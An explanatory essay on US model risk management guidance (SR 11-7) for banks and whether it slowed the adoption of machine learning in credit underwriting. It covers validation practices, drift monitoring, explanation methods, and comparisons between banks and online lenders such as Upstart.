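# Model risk management rules and the adoption of machine learning in banking

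## What the 2011 guidance asked of banks, and how its effect could be measured

Model risk management is the set of policies, people and checks a bank uses to control the harm its own quantitative models can do. From April 2011 to April 2026, the main US text on the subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises bank holding companies and many state-chartered banks, and the OCC supervises national banks. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it.

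The 21-page guidance never mentions machine learning, but its definition of a model covers most of it. For fifteen years, US banks therefore had to take the guidance into account if they wanted to use models learned from data for lending, pricing or monitoring. Its checks may have held banks back, or they may have given banks enough confidence to use methods they would otherwise have avoided. Testing either claim requires some knowledge of what supervisors asked for and how they got banks to comply.

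### Why banks use models, and what a learned model changes

Banks make the same kind of decision many thousands of times and find out only later whether it was right. Lenders must estimate which applicants will repay, and trading desks must price contracts that nobody traded that day. Models use past data to make these estimates cheaply and consistently. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin that preceded the 2011 guidance, already listed credit scoring, trading risk and the valuation of financial instruments as routine uses, and gave cheaper computing as one reason models had become more common.

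In lending, the traditional tool is a logistic regression. It estimates the probability $p$ that a borrower will default from a few facts $x_1,\dots,x_k$ about that borrower, such as income or the number of missed payments:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k$$

The modeller chooses which facts to include and the form of the equation, and estimates only the weights $\beta$ from the data. A reviewer can check each weight in turn. If the weight on missed payments is negative, so that more missed payments lower the estimated risk, something has probably gone wrong, and a reviewer needs no special skill to notice it.

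A boosted-tree model, one of the commonest kinds of machine learning for data in tables, replaces the right-hand side with a sum of small decision trees:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=F_0+\nu\sum_{m=1}^{M}h_m(x)$$

Each tree $h_m$ is a short series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether income is above 40,000 dollars or whether the borrower has missed more than two payments, that ends in a number. The algorithm fits one tree, computes the errors, fits the next tree to those errors, and repeats for perhaps hundreds of rounds. The small factor $\nu$ limits each tree's contribution. If missed payments matter more for borrowers with short credit histories in the data, the trees will pick up that pattern without anyone specifying it in advance. They will also pick up chance patterns, and a reviewer has no list of weights in which to spot them.

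*Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) describes this as trading one kind of risk for another. A handcrafted model is fairly robust to errors in the data, and a reviewer can more easily detect when its form is inadequate. In a learned model, the training data become part of the model, so gaps in the data cause flaws in the output. A model trained on calm years may do badly in a crisis even if the sample includes a few crisis months, because training mostly rewards accuracy on common cases. The paper deals with neural networks that price and hedge options, but the point also applies to loan models. The validator of a boosted-tree model spends less time on the equation and more on the data and on how the model behaves under testing.

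### What supervisors expected

The Federal Reserve and OCC define a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Methods based partly or wholly on expert judgement also count if their output is quantitative. A boosted-tree model that predicts defaults clearly meets this definition, but it is less clear whether a program that drafts letters to customers does.

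The agencies say models can do harm in two ways. A model may contain errors, from the choice of theory to the computer code. Or the bank may misuse a sound model, for example by applying it to a new product or continuing to use it after customers have changed their behaviour. The risk grows with the model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of the possible damage. Risk also accumulates across models that share data or assumptions, and reviewing each model separately would not reveal this.

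Under the guidance, control begins with development. Developers should state the model's purpose, document its design, compare it with alternatives, show that the data suit the purpose, and test it with extreme inputs and under unusual market conditions. They should also be able to support the design with published research and sound industry practice. In 2011, a bank could cite decades of both for logistic regression in lending, but much less for boosted trees.

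The next step is validation, a check by people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in the result. Developers may run some of the tests if an independent party critically reviews their work and runs its own tests as well. Validation has three parts.

The first is an evaluation of conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the evidence for the method, variables and assumptions. They change inputs slightly and check that the output moves by a plausible amount, then change several at once to reveal interactions. The agencies treat a large jump after a small change as a possible sign of an unstable model. Boosted trees make this test awkward because their output moves in steps. For example, the output may stay the same as income rises from $39,000 to $39,999, then change at $40,000.

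Ongoing monitoring, the second part, starts on the first day of real use. Staff verify that the data feeds and code work as designed and compare the model's output with that of a benchmark model. They also track overrides, cases where a loan officer or other user sets aside the model's answer. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve on the model's results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

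The third part, outcomes analysis, compares forecasts with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to develop the model. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. It then predicts 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}=14$, and the count should fall between 173 and 227 about 95% of the time. A count of 260 calls for an investigation, although a realistic range would be wider because recessions hit many borrowers at once. Machine learning practitioners usually judge a model on holdout data, which are records set aside from the development sample. The agencies say such tests are an important part of development but do not replace back-testing. Back-testing takes years for long loans, so the agencies also ask banks to use early-warning measures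 in the meantime.

Banks have to do some validation before a model goes live, in proportion to the risk. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixes them. If data are too scarce for full validation, the bank can still use the model if it documents the gap, tells senior management, and adds other controls. The bank should validate material changes and review every model at least once a year. The same requirements apply in principle to purchased models, but vendors may refuse to show their code, in which case the bank has to rely more on sensitivity tests and its own outcome data.

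The bank also keeps a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates, among other things. The board of directors is ultimately responsible. In practice it delegates the work to senior managers, who report back on significant model risk, while the board makes sure that total model risk stays within its tolerance. Internal audit checks whether the whole arrangement operates as written.

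The agencies' guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have stronger incentives when they are separate from the developers and their pay does not depend on a quick approval. To be competent, they need to understand both the mathematics and the line of business. Their influence comes from formal authority, rank and support from senior managers, and the agencies suggest checking the record for cases where validation changed or restricted a model. The agencies say a bank cannot leave the job to the people who use the model, because users seldom question an error that works in their favour.

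How much of this a model needs depends on its importance and complexity. Banks put that principle into practice through tiering, which ranks models so that the most important and complex get the strictest checks and simple models with minor uses get light ones. A complex machine learning model used in decisions with large financial effects therefore gets the strictest review.

### From bulletin to expectation

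Most of this predated 2011. The OCC's 2000 bulletin had already named three validation procedures: independent review of the logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with later events. It described as best practice a rule that no model enters production until an independent unit has documented its tests and approved it. Smaller banks without such a unit could have senior management approve the models used for pricing and risk limits. At a 2006 workshop, the OCC said it was examining banks' validation processes and called validation costly and critically dependent on expertise. The 2011 guidance, which the OCC wrote with the Federal Reserve, widened the scope beyond validation to include development, use and governance.

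The guidance was then extended to more institutions in stages. The OCC (2011) bulletin that carried it withdrew the one from 2000, and from January 2012 the guidance also applied to federal savings associations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, did not adopt it until June 2017, according to the OCC (2026) bulletin that announced the guidance's replacement.

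Supervisory guidance lacks the force of law, so a bank that departed from the 2011 text broke no regulation. The text carried weight because examiners could check banks' practices against it. They visit most banks every year or so and work in the largest ones all year round, with access to any internal document they want, including the inventories and validation reports that the guidance called for. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) sent the text to the heads of supervision at the regional Reserve Banks and described it as a tool for both banks and supervisors. When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written criticism that falls short of an enforcement action. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *May I Offer You Some Guidance?*, a critical commentary, quotes a Federal Reserve letter of June 2013 that describes such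 matters as issues that "must be addressed".

Tarullo (2022), in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, uses a hypothetical case to show how the model risk guidance can affect a bank without being enforced. The bank relies on a consulting firm for its credit risk models, and examiners find that nobody has updated them for recent defaults. They issue a matter requiring attention, citing the guidance's sentence about validating vendor models. A few months later, having seen little progress, they lower the bank's management rating. Their letter explaining the downgrade doesn't cite the guidance, though several of its criticisms are similar to points in the text. Tarullo is defending supervisors' powers, but he knows the process firsthand, having overseen supervision as a Federal Reserve governor from 2009 to 2017.

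Interviews also show that banks are under pressure to follow guidance. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo (2019) interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups across eight regulatory fields. The paper presents banks as a prime example of firms that follow guidance to keep an agency's trust. A bank can hardly comply with every binding rule all the time, so it wants examiners to see its lapses as honest mistakes. A poor rating can hinder a merger or the opening of a new branch. One former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner "it was only guidance". The interviewees were discussing bank guidance in general, so their accounts don't show how much this pressure affected banks' use of models, let alone machine learning.

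The legal status of the guidance stayed unsettled. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that the guidance was a "rule" the Federal Reserve should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The GAO reasoned that the guidance had a substantial impact on banks, but this was a legal judgement about what the text could lead banks to do, not a measurement of its effect. Meanwhile, trade groups had petitioned the agencies to bind themselves to a 2018 statement on the limits of guidance, and the OCC did so in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). Examiners would no longer criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they could still cite guidance in writing as an example of sound practice. It is hard to tell from outside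 how much this changed examinations.

Six months later the OCC published *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners that turned the guidance into about fifty pages of examination procedures and questionnaires. It explicitly mentions machine learning. The OCC writes that some AI may meet the definition of a model and that, whether or not it does, controls should match the risk of the function it supports. Controls may be "significantly less robust" for quantitative tools that are not models. So the pressure on banks to follow the guidance probably changed over the fifteen years that its wording stayed the same, and any estimate of the guidance's effect is an average over those changes.

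### What it would mean to slow adoption, and five ways it could happen

Let $A(t)$ be the share of a given kind of decision, such as credit-card approvals, that banks make with machine learning at time $t$. Let $A_0(t)$ be what that share would have been without the guidance. The guidance slowed adoption at time $t$ if $A(t)<A_0(t)$ and sped it up if $A(t)>A_0(t)$. Slower adoption can be what the agencies intended, because they told banks to reject models with flaws too severe to fix, and rejecting a machine-learning model for that reason lowers $A(t)$.

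If the guidance only delays adoption by $d$ months, then $A(t)=A_0(t-d)$. The gap between the two curves is widest while adoption is rising fastest, and it closes once every bank that wants the technology has it. A permanent cost lowers the maximum level of adoption, so the gap stays open. Researchers cannot distinguish a delay from a permanent cost using a survey from a single year.

The most obvious way the guidance could affect adoption is through the fixed cost of compliance. Documentation, an independent reviewer and an inventory cost much the same whether a model decides on a thousand loans or a million. In a hypothetical case, validating a boosted-tree model costs 300,000 dollars, and its better predictions save 0.1% of the loan book a year. A bank with 10 billion dollars of loans would save 10 million a year, far more than the validation cost, while a bank with 100 million would save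 100,000 a year and need three years to break even. The guidance allows smaller banks a simpler approach, which reduces this disadvantage but does not remove it. Much of the cost also falls on a bank's first machine learning model, because the bank must find validators who understand the method, and later models cost less to validate.

Delay before use is separate from cost, because even a bank with ample money has to wait for its validators. The wait recurs with every material change, and machine learning models lend themselves to frequent retraining. The 2011 guidance leaves each bank to decide whether retraining counts as a material change. The bank at least controls this process internally, whereas an outside agency that controls approval can use delay to influence companies. Parrillo reports that carmakers defer to the Environmental Protection Agency on emissions partly because a year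 or two of unanswered questions is enough for a competitor to get ahead but too short a delay to sue over. US supervisors did not have that power over most bank models.

Uncertainty about what examiners will accept can stop a project before it starts. The Federal Reserve and OCC set no numerical thresholds and listed no approved methods. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, counts this flexibility as a strength, since supervisors could apply the text to new techniques without rewriting it, and a bank could make its case from several pieces of evidence that would each be inconclusive alone. That seems right, but the flexibility also means that a bank cannot know beforehand whether its examiner will find the evidence sufficient. A cautious bank may wait for others to go first, though it learns little from watching them because supervisory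 ratings are confidential. This deterrent effect is hard to measure because there is almost no record of models that were never proposed.

The fourth channel works in the opposite direction, because validation can build skills and management trust that make machine learning easier to adopt. The OCC argued as early as 2000 that validation improves models and shows managers the models' strengths and weaknesses, so that they can rely on the results with more confidence. This was the supervisors' own case for their policy, and the OCC's bulletin gave no data to support it. A chief risk officer who would refuse an opaque model on its developers' word might accept it if it was approved by an independent team with a record of rejecting bad models. Banks that had spent years checking data and tracking outcomes also had some of the processes that machine learning needs. However, validators who made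 their careers on regressions may prefer them to machine learning.

Finally, the guidance may have shifted machine learning towards uses that attract less scrutiny without changing the total amount of it. Review is lighter for models with lower stakes, and lighter still for tools outside the guidance's definition of a model, so a bank can gain experience with the technology under less review by starting with marketing or document sorting. The guidance also calls for banks to compare each model with alternatives, and a bank can use a boosted-tree model as the benchmark for a regression without ever using it to decide on a loan. Surveys that count such benchmarks as machine learning use will report more adoption than surveys that don't.

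The channels can all operate at once, but each would leave a different mark if it were the main one.

| Channel | Likely direction | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Slower | Adoption drops steeply with bank size, even in uses that suit small banks |
| Delay before use | Slower for a time | Long gaps between a finished model and its first use; uncovered firms lead at first, then lose their lead |
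| Uncertainty about examiners | Slower | Few proposals; a jump after supervisors clarify their view, with requirements unchanged |
| Skills and trust | Faster | Banks with strong validation teams move into weighty uses before similar banks without them |
| Shift between uses | Sideways | Plenty of machine learning in lightly reviewed uses and little in lending or capital, at the same bank |

### Why rising adoption proves little

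Researchers can observe $A(t)$ but not $A_0(t)$, and there are good reasons to think that $A_0(t)$ rose too. By 2021, as Cohen and colleagues note, a modeller could build a state-of-the-art model in a few lines of packaged code with free software and rented computing power. Those changes reached every industry. So even if banks used more machine learning in 2025 than in 2011, the guidance could have helped adoption, had no effect, or delayed it by several years.

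Low adoption does not prove that the guidance did harm either, because a bank may choose not to use machine learning when it does not help, even if the rules allow it. Cohen and colleagues report a test by Ruf and Wang on the hedging of options. A crude rule, which multiplied the textbook hedge by 0.9 for one type of option and 1.1 for the other, beat 14 of 16 competing models with daily rebalancing, including all the neural networks trained on past examples. The setting was simple and ignored trading costs, so the test does not settle whether machine learning helps, even for options.

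Comparing banks with each other can also mislead, because the largest banks face the most intensive supervision and have the most data, money and specialists. The comparison would show more adoption at the more closely supervised banks even if supervision had no effect on adoption or slightly reduced it.

A better approach looks for firms, uses or dates that the guidance covered and sets them beside others that it did not. In the simplest version one measures adoption in both groups before and after the guidance takes hold, and takes the difference between the two changes:

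$$\text{effect}\approx(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})-(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})$$

Here $C$ is adoption in the covered group and $U$ is adoption in the uncovered one. Cheaper software raises both, so the subtraction removes its effect. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the guidance, adoption would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

The natural firm-level comparison is between banks and lenders that no bank supervisor examines, but these groups also differ in other ways, such as their funding and the age of their computer systems. The guidance also tells banks to demand development evidence and test results from their vendors, so it partly affects technology companies that sell models to banks, even though they aren't subject to it. The comparison then understates the guidance's effect.

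Two uses inside one bank share a board, a budget and a validation team, which removes most of those differences. But some uses suit machine learning better than others, and other laws affect some more than others. Lending is the clearest example. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give specific reasons when they turn down a consumer, and O'Shaughnessy suggests that this may steer them towards more interpretable models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act, once warned that uncertainty over how AI fits existing regulation might be slowing AI's adoption in credit underwriting. That warning concerned the regulatory framework as a whole, so it doesn't show that the 2011 guidance alone had this effect.

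The guidance's key dates give only imperfect comparisons for measuring its effect. April 2011 is a poor starting point because national banks had worked under the 2000 bulletin for a decade and supervision was tightening in many areas after the financial crisis. June 2017, when the FDIC adopted the text, seems more promising because machine learning was by then a practical option and one set of banks came under the guidance six years after the rest. But many of those banks belonged to holding companies that the Federal Reserve had covered since 2011, and FDIC examiners could have read the text long before their agency adopted it. The replacement of the guidance in April 2026 provides another date for comparison, but only a few months have passed since then.

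## Consumer credit in the United States: banks and non-bank lenders

Banks and online lenders compete for many of the same borrowers and follow the same consumer protection laws, but supervisors applied the 2011 guidance directly only to banks. If the guidance slowed banks' adoption of machine learning, online lenders should have adopted the technology first. They did, but they also had newer computer systems and had done business online from the start. To judge how much of their lead comes from the guidance, it helps to know what boosted trees offer a lender and what a bank had to do before using them.

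### What boosted trees offer a lender

FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies new data and technology in lending, built credit models of both kinds from the same records. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) began with 750,266 US consumers who had opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They kept the 424,546 who had a credit score and usable bank account records. An account counted as a default if, within twelve months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind, went bankrupt or lost the collateral, or the lender wrote off the debt. About 2.25% of accounts defaulted.

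The researchers then fitted a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model to data from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's repayment records. The regression was a fair benchmark because it followed common bank practice, with borrowers split into five groups by credit history and a separate equation fitted to each. They built the boosted-tree model with XGBoost, a popular program for such models. They compared the two models on 107,789 accounts that were not used to train either one.

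The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not default. Guessing would score 0.5. The regression scored 0.865 and the boosted trees 0.883, so the trees ranked about 18 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly.

To estimate the effect on lending, Zhao and Cochran simulated a cautious lender that approves everyone with a predicted default risk of 3% or less. The regression approved 65.2% of applicants. The trees approved 2.5 percentage points more, a rise of nearly 4%, and approved at least 9% fewer of the people who later defaulted. With cut-offs of 5% and 7%, which suit lenders to riskier customers, the rise in approvals shrank or turned negative, but the trees cut the number of approved defaulters by even more. Mainstream banks would therefore gain customers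 and subprime lenders would mostly avoid losses, so it is hard to argue that banks moved slowly because they had less to gain.

The sample behind these figures included only people who had obtained credit from someone, and it leaned towards people with high scores and incomes. The researchers assumed that every good loan earns the same amount and every bad loan loses the same amount. They also let XGBoost use nearly every available variable and skipped much of the testing a bank would do, so the 4% is closer to what the method can do without a bank's restrictions than to what a bank would get. Earlier studies they cite disagree about approvals, finding anything from little effect to a substantial increase. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the researchers' work.

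### Taking the model through validation

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how large banks validate lending models like this boosted-tree model. FinRegLab drafted it shortly before the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, with Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony, in a working group that the OCC had convened.

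Validators would start with the data and probably ask why 43% of the original consumers are missing. Most were excluded because their bank account records were poor or incomplete. This model uses only credit bureau data and doesn't need those records, but the researchers excluded these consumers to compare it with models that do. Validators would also count defaults within each type of borrower. The development sample has 211,237 accounts but only 4,706 defaults, so a small group may contain too few defaults for the trees to learn anything reliable. They would also look for leakage, where a variable contains information the lender could not have had on the day of the decision.

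The validators would then try to rebuild the model from the data. This is routine for a regression, but XGBoost built this model using a random 6% of the variables and 92% of the accounts at a time. Unless the developers recorded the random seed and the software versions, the validators will get a slightly different model.

This model has 1,414 trees, each up to seven levels deep, so a single tree can produce as many as 128 different values. A bank can restrict such a model by limiting the depth of the trees, cutting the number of variables, or imposing a monotonic constraint, which forces predicted risk to move in only one direction as a variable rises. The constraint seems harmless for missed payments but may not be for credit use. FinRegLab reports that models often predict the lowest risk for people who use a moderate amount of their available credit, and a monotonic constraint would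 flatten one side of that pattern and lose some accuracy. Banks tend to favour models with fewer variables, while non-banks are more likely to use thousands.

After adding the constraints, the bank compares the trees with a regression again. Banks generally put a complex model forward only if it predicts better than a simpler one, but they differ on how much better it has to be. If the constraints cut the gain in the accuracy measure from 0.018 to, say, 0.003, many would keep the regression. Some banks also look at the "swap set", the applicants whom one model would approve and the other would decline. The financial gain from switching models depends on these applicants, but the evidence about them is the weakest because the bank has no repayment record for people it used to turn away.

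A strong test of the model uses accounts opened after the development period. Zhao and Cochran could not run one because the pandemic began soon after their data ended. Instead, they held back July 2018, November 2018 and March 2019 and trained on the months in between. Other modellers do the same when they lack later data, but the test and training accounts then come from the same economy, which tends to overstate accuracy. The trees might lose more accuracy than the regression in a recession, and this test could not detect that. A bank's validators would probably ask for newer data or attach conditions.

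If validators find a problem with a model's design only at the end, the developers may have to start again. Many banks therefore let validators comment on the main design choices while the model is being built, and keep the formal review separate. This should let the bank use the model sooner, although developers and validators may find it harder to disagree after working together for months.

Validators also need to know why the model scores people as it does. The most common tool is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the things that contributed to it. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when the variables in a set $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest take values from a reference group, such as approved borrowers. With $n$ variables, the contribution of variable $i$ is

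$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of variable $i$ is the average change in the prediction from adding that variable, across every order in which the variables could be added. For example, a model with only two variables, missed payments and card balances, might predict a risk of 2% for the reference group, 6% with the applicant's missed payments alone, 4% with the applicant's balances alone, and 12% with both. Missed payments add 4 percentage points if they come first and 8 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 6. Balances add 2 if they come first and 6 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 4. The two values add up to the 10-point gap between the applicant and the reference group.

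Validators can check whether a model treats each variable sensibly by calculating how much it contributes to the scores of thousands of applicants. The results depend on the choice of reference group and become less stable when several variables measure nearly the same thing, so a few banks validate the explanation tool as well as the model.

Validators can then approve the model with limits. They might allow it only for applicants with established credit histories, because the sample included few people without them. Or the bank could use it for a "second look", running it only on applicants whom the existing model has declined. This is a cautious way to pilot the new model, but the bank gives up part of the benefit, because the new model can only add approvals and cannot screen out bad risks that the existing model accepts.

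### Monitoring for drift

After launch, staff watch for signs that applicants no longer resemble the people in the development data. A standard measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into score bands and compares the share it expected in each band, $e_i$, with the share it actually sees, $a_i$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

If a bank expected half of its applicants in each of two bands but sees 60% in the first and 40% in the second, the first band contributes $0.1\times\ln 1.2\approx0.018$ and the second contributes $-0.1\times\ln 0.8\approx0.022$, so the total is about 0.04. Under a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is a minor change and a total above 0.25 is a large one. A shift to 75% and 25% would give 0.27.

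The index measures changes in who applies, not a loss of accuracy. It may rise sharply when the bank advertises to a new group of customers, even if the predictions stay good, and it may not change when borrowers with the same records start to default more often.

Banks also calculate the index for individual variables, a practice that machine learning has forced them to change. An alarm on any variable is worth investigating in a regression with fifteen of them, but in a machine learning model with a thousand, staff would spend their time on variables that barely affect the score. FinRegLab reports that some banks now give more weight to the most predictive variables, and that some look for unusual combinations of values as well as shifts in single variables. Many also set conditions in advance under which they can refit a model on new data without repeating the full validation. This should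 greatly shorten the repeated delays that the 2011 guidance could cause for frequently updated models.

### Online lenders moved first

Upstart, founded in 2012, is one of the best-documented machine learning lenders in the United States. It runs an online marketplace where people apply for loans made by banks and credit unions. In an application to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Upstart (2020) described a machine learning model for deciding whether to approve applicants and what rate to charge them.

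The evidence for the wider market is thinner. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), which drew on industry interviews, found that both banks and non-banks were using machine learning for credit decisions, with non-bank use "more established". Adoption was furthest ahead in credit cards and unsecured personal loans. FinRegLab attributed the non-banks' lead to digital business models, newer lending platforms, and differences in risk management and oversight. Only the last of these has much to do with supervision, and FinRegLab did not estimate how much each one mattered.

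Machine learning was probably handling a small share of US credit applications in 2021, a decade after the guidance appeared. According to FinRegLab's *Adoption of Machine Learning Underwriting Models in U.S. Credit Markets Is Intensifying* (2021), the models assessed tens of thousands of consumers and small business owners a week. Zhao and Cochran estimate that about 55 million new credit card accounts in 2023 had cut-offs similar to their cautious lender's. That is roughly a million a week, which is far more even allowing for the different years.

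Zhao and Cochran wrote in 2025 that adoption had accelerated over several years, mainly among large banks and fintech firms. An early lead for uncovered firms that large banks later start to close is roughly what one would expect if the guidance mainly caused delay, but also if banks were slowly replacing old computer systems. None of these sources gives the share of decisions that either group made with machine learning in any year, so they show that uncovered firms adopted it first but not how large their lead was.

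### How banks passed the guidance on

The guidance also affected online lenders indirectly, which weakens the comparison between them and banks. On a loan made through Upstart, the partner bank is the legal lender. It sets limits such as the maximum interest rate, the minimum credit score and the target loss rate, and Upstart's model works within them. Because the 2011 guidance also covered purchased models, the bank needed evidence that Upstart's model was sound.

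In a letter to the bank regulators, Upstart (2024) wrote that it generally tries to follow the same model risk principles as its bank partners. It gives the banks documents on the model's design, checks performance monthly, and pays an outside firm, Kroll, to validate the personal loan model every year. Kroll reviews the model's conceptual soundness, inputs and code, compares it with three benchmark models, and back-tests its predictions. These practices closely follow the 2011 guidance, which no bank supervisor had applied to Upstart directly. This is Upstart's own account, but its partners could check most of it.

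The gap between banks and online lenders therefore understates any slowing effect of the guidance. The arrangement also makes it unclear which firms have adopted machine learning. By 2024 Upstart had more than 100 bank and credit union partners, which would count as users of machine learning if adoption were attributed to the legal lender. If it were attributed to the firm that built the model, only Upstart would count.

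It is harder to learn about the banks that did not sign up. Upstart (2021) told regulators that many banks, especially medium-sized and larger ones, saw significant uncertainty in buying a lending model, and it named the 2011 guidance as one of the causes. In 2024, Upstart wrote that the continuing costs of oversight were not "overly burdensome or prohibitive" for banks. Both statements may be true, since the second is based on experience with banks that had decided to join. Both also suited Upstart, which in 2021 wanted clearer rules that would help it sell and in 2024 was answering regulators who were looking into the risks of such bank partnerships.

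Upstart's figures on the benefits need similar care. It reports that in 2023 its model approved 101% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 38% lower. The increase in approvals is far larger than FinRegLab's 4%, but Upstart chose a benchmark based on criteria such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio, whereas Zhao and Cochran's regression used detailed credit bureau data. Upstart's model also uses other kinds of data, so its figure does not isolate the effect of machine learning.

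Zhao and Cochran had no test on later data, but the pandemic provided something closer to one for Upstart's model. Girouard (2021), Upstart's chief executive, told Congress that the pandemic had no material effect on the loans its bank partners held, even though unemployment rose from 4% to more than 14%. Government relief payments supported borrowers of every kind in those months, so the result is weaker evidence for the model than the rise in unemployment suggests.

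### Was the duty to explain refusals the real brake?

Another possible reason banks held back is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give declined consumers specific reasons in an adverse action notice. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the main factors that hurt the applicant's score. Both laws apply to banks and non-banks.

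A lender can read the reasons for a denial from a regression's weights, but boosted trees require a method such as Shapley values, and the raw output can still be unhelpful. FinRegLab gives the example of a declined applicant whose four largest contributions, with values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, all come from late card payments, measured on two types of card over 30 and 90 days. A notice limited to four reasons would in effect list late payments four times. If the lender adds these values together, late payments score 0.7, high credit use 0.2, and large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy 0.1 each, so the applicant learns about all four problems.

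The lender can test whether these reasons are accurate. It replaces the applicant's late-payment figures with those of a randomly chosen good applicant, leaves everything else unchanged, and rescores the application. Predicted risk should fall, and late payments should move down the list of reasons. Repeating this for each reason and for many applicants is a reasonable but imperfect check, because related variables may carry some of the same risk.

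Lenders at first had weaker tools for explaining a model's decisions. Some early adopters built a second, simpler model to approximate the first and used it to find the reasons they gave applicants. FinRegLab writes that practitioners now widely regard this method as too inaccurate for adverse action notices. The duty to give reasons was therefore a real technical obstacle, especially before Shapley-based tools became common.

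Whether it explains the gap between banks and online lenders is another matter. Let $A_N$ and $A_B$ be the shares of decisions that non-banks and banks make with machine learning. Then, roughly,

$$A_N-A_B=G+(D_B-D_N)+O$$

Here $G$ is the amount by which the guidance lowered adoption at banks beyond any effect it had on non-banks, $D_B$ and $D_N$ are the amounts by which the notice duty lowered adoption in each group, and $O$ covers everything else, including the age of computer systems. If the duty was equally hard on both groups, the two $D$ terms cancel. In that case, the duty could explain why machine learning came later to lending decisions than to other financial uses, as FinRegLab had observed by 2021, but not why banks trailed online lenders.

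Consumer law may well weigh more heavily on banks than on non-bank lenders, because banks are supervised more closely. Model risk guidance may be part of the reason. *From gatekeeper to coach*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a large bank that had moved its credit decisions onto opaque machine learning models. A model risk manager asked how the bank would explain its decisions to declined applicants. It makes little sense to ask whether the guidance or the law slowed adoption in that case, because the reviewer's job came from model risk management and the objection came from consumer law.

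Second-look pilots are some of the better evidence that the notice duty mattered. Many lenders leave the second model out of their notices on the grounds that the first model made the negative decision. A bank that uses machine learning this way avoids most of the difficulty with explanations, but it still has to validate the model. If validation had been the only obstacle, the second-look design would have been less attractive. However, the design also avoids complaints from people whom the first model would have approved, and a limited use may qualify for a lighter review.

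In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders must still give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions when they rely on complex algorithms. A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders against picking reasons from the official sample form if those were not the real ones. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal might have provided a test, since adoption of machine learning should have jumped afterwards if the bureau's interpretation had been the main obstacle.

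No jump is visible in the evidence so far, but this is a weak test because a careful bank had little reason to relax. The statute and its regulation remain in force and still require specific, accurate reasons. The 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day also keep some practical value, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how consumers' lawyers can continue to use them (NCLC, 2025).

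When FinRegLab announced its framework nearly a year later, it reported that uncertainty about regulatory expectations, compliance processes and technical implementation had affected adoption, particularly at small and mid-sized banks. However, the four banks in its working group are all large, and banks have an interest in describing supervision as unclear. The finding also groups model risk management, consumer law and engineering together without ranking them. Upstart likewise raised several issues together in its reply to a 2021 request for information, asking the agencies to revise their guidance on model risk, fair lending and outside vendors all at once.

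The notice duty probably slowed the adoption of machine learning in lending at both banks and non-bank lenders, and it clearly influenced how they build and deploy their models. It is less convincing as the main reason that banks started later. The 2011 guidance and old computer systems are both plausible parts of that reason, but nobody has published the data needed to separate their effects.

### Machine learning as a check on other models

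Banks also used machine learning to build challenger models, which validators use as benchmarks for a bank's main model. The guidance may have encouraged this use. A boosted-tree challenger produces no adverse action notices, so its opacity does less harm.

Suppose a bank's regression gives a group of borrowers with modest incomes and long credit histories a 5% risk of default, while the challenger model gives them 2%. The validators can check how many of those borrowers defaulted. If the challenger was right, the developers can add a term for that combination to the regression, which improves the model and keeps it fully explainable. FinRegLab's 2021 report describes a similar practice during development, in which lenders used machine learning to find new variables for their traditional models.

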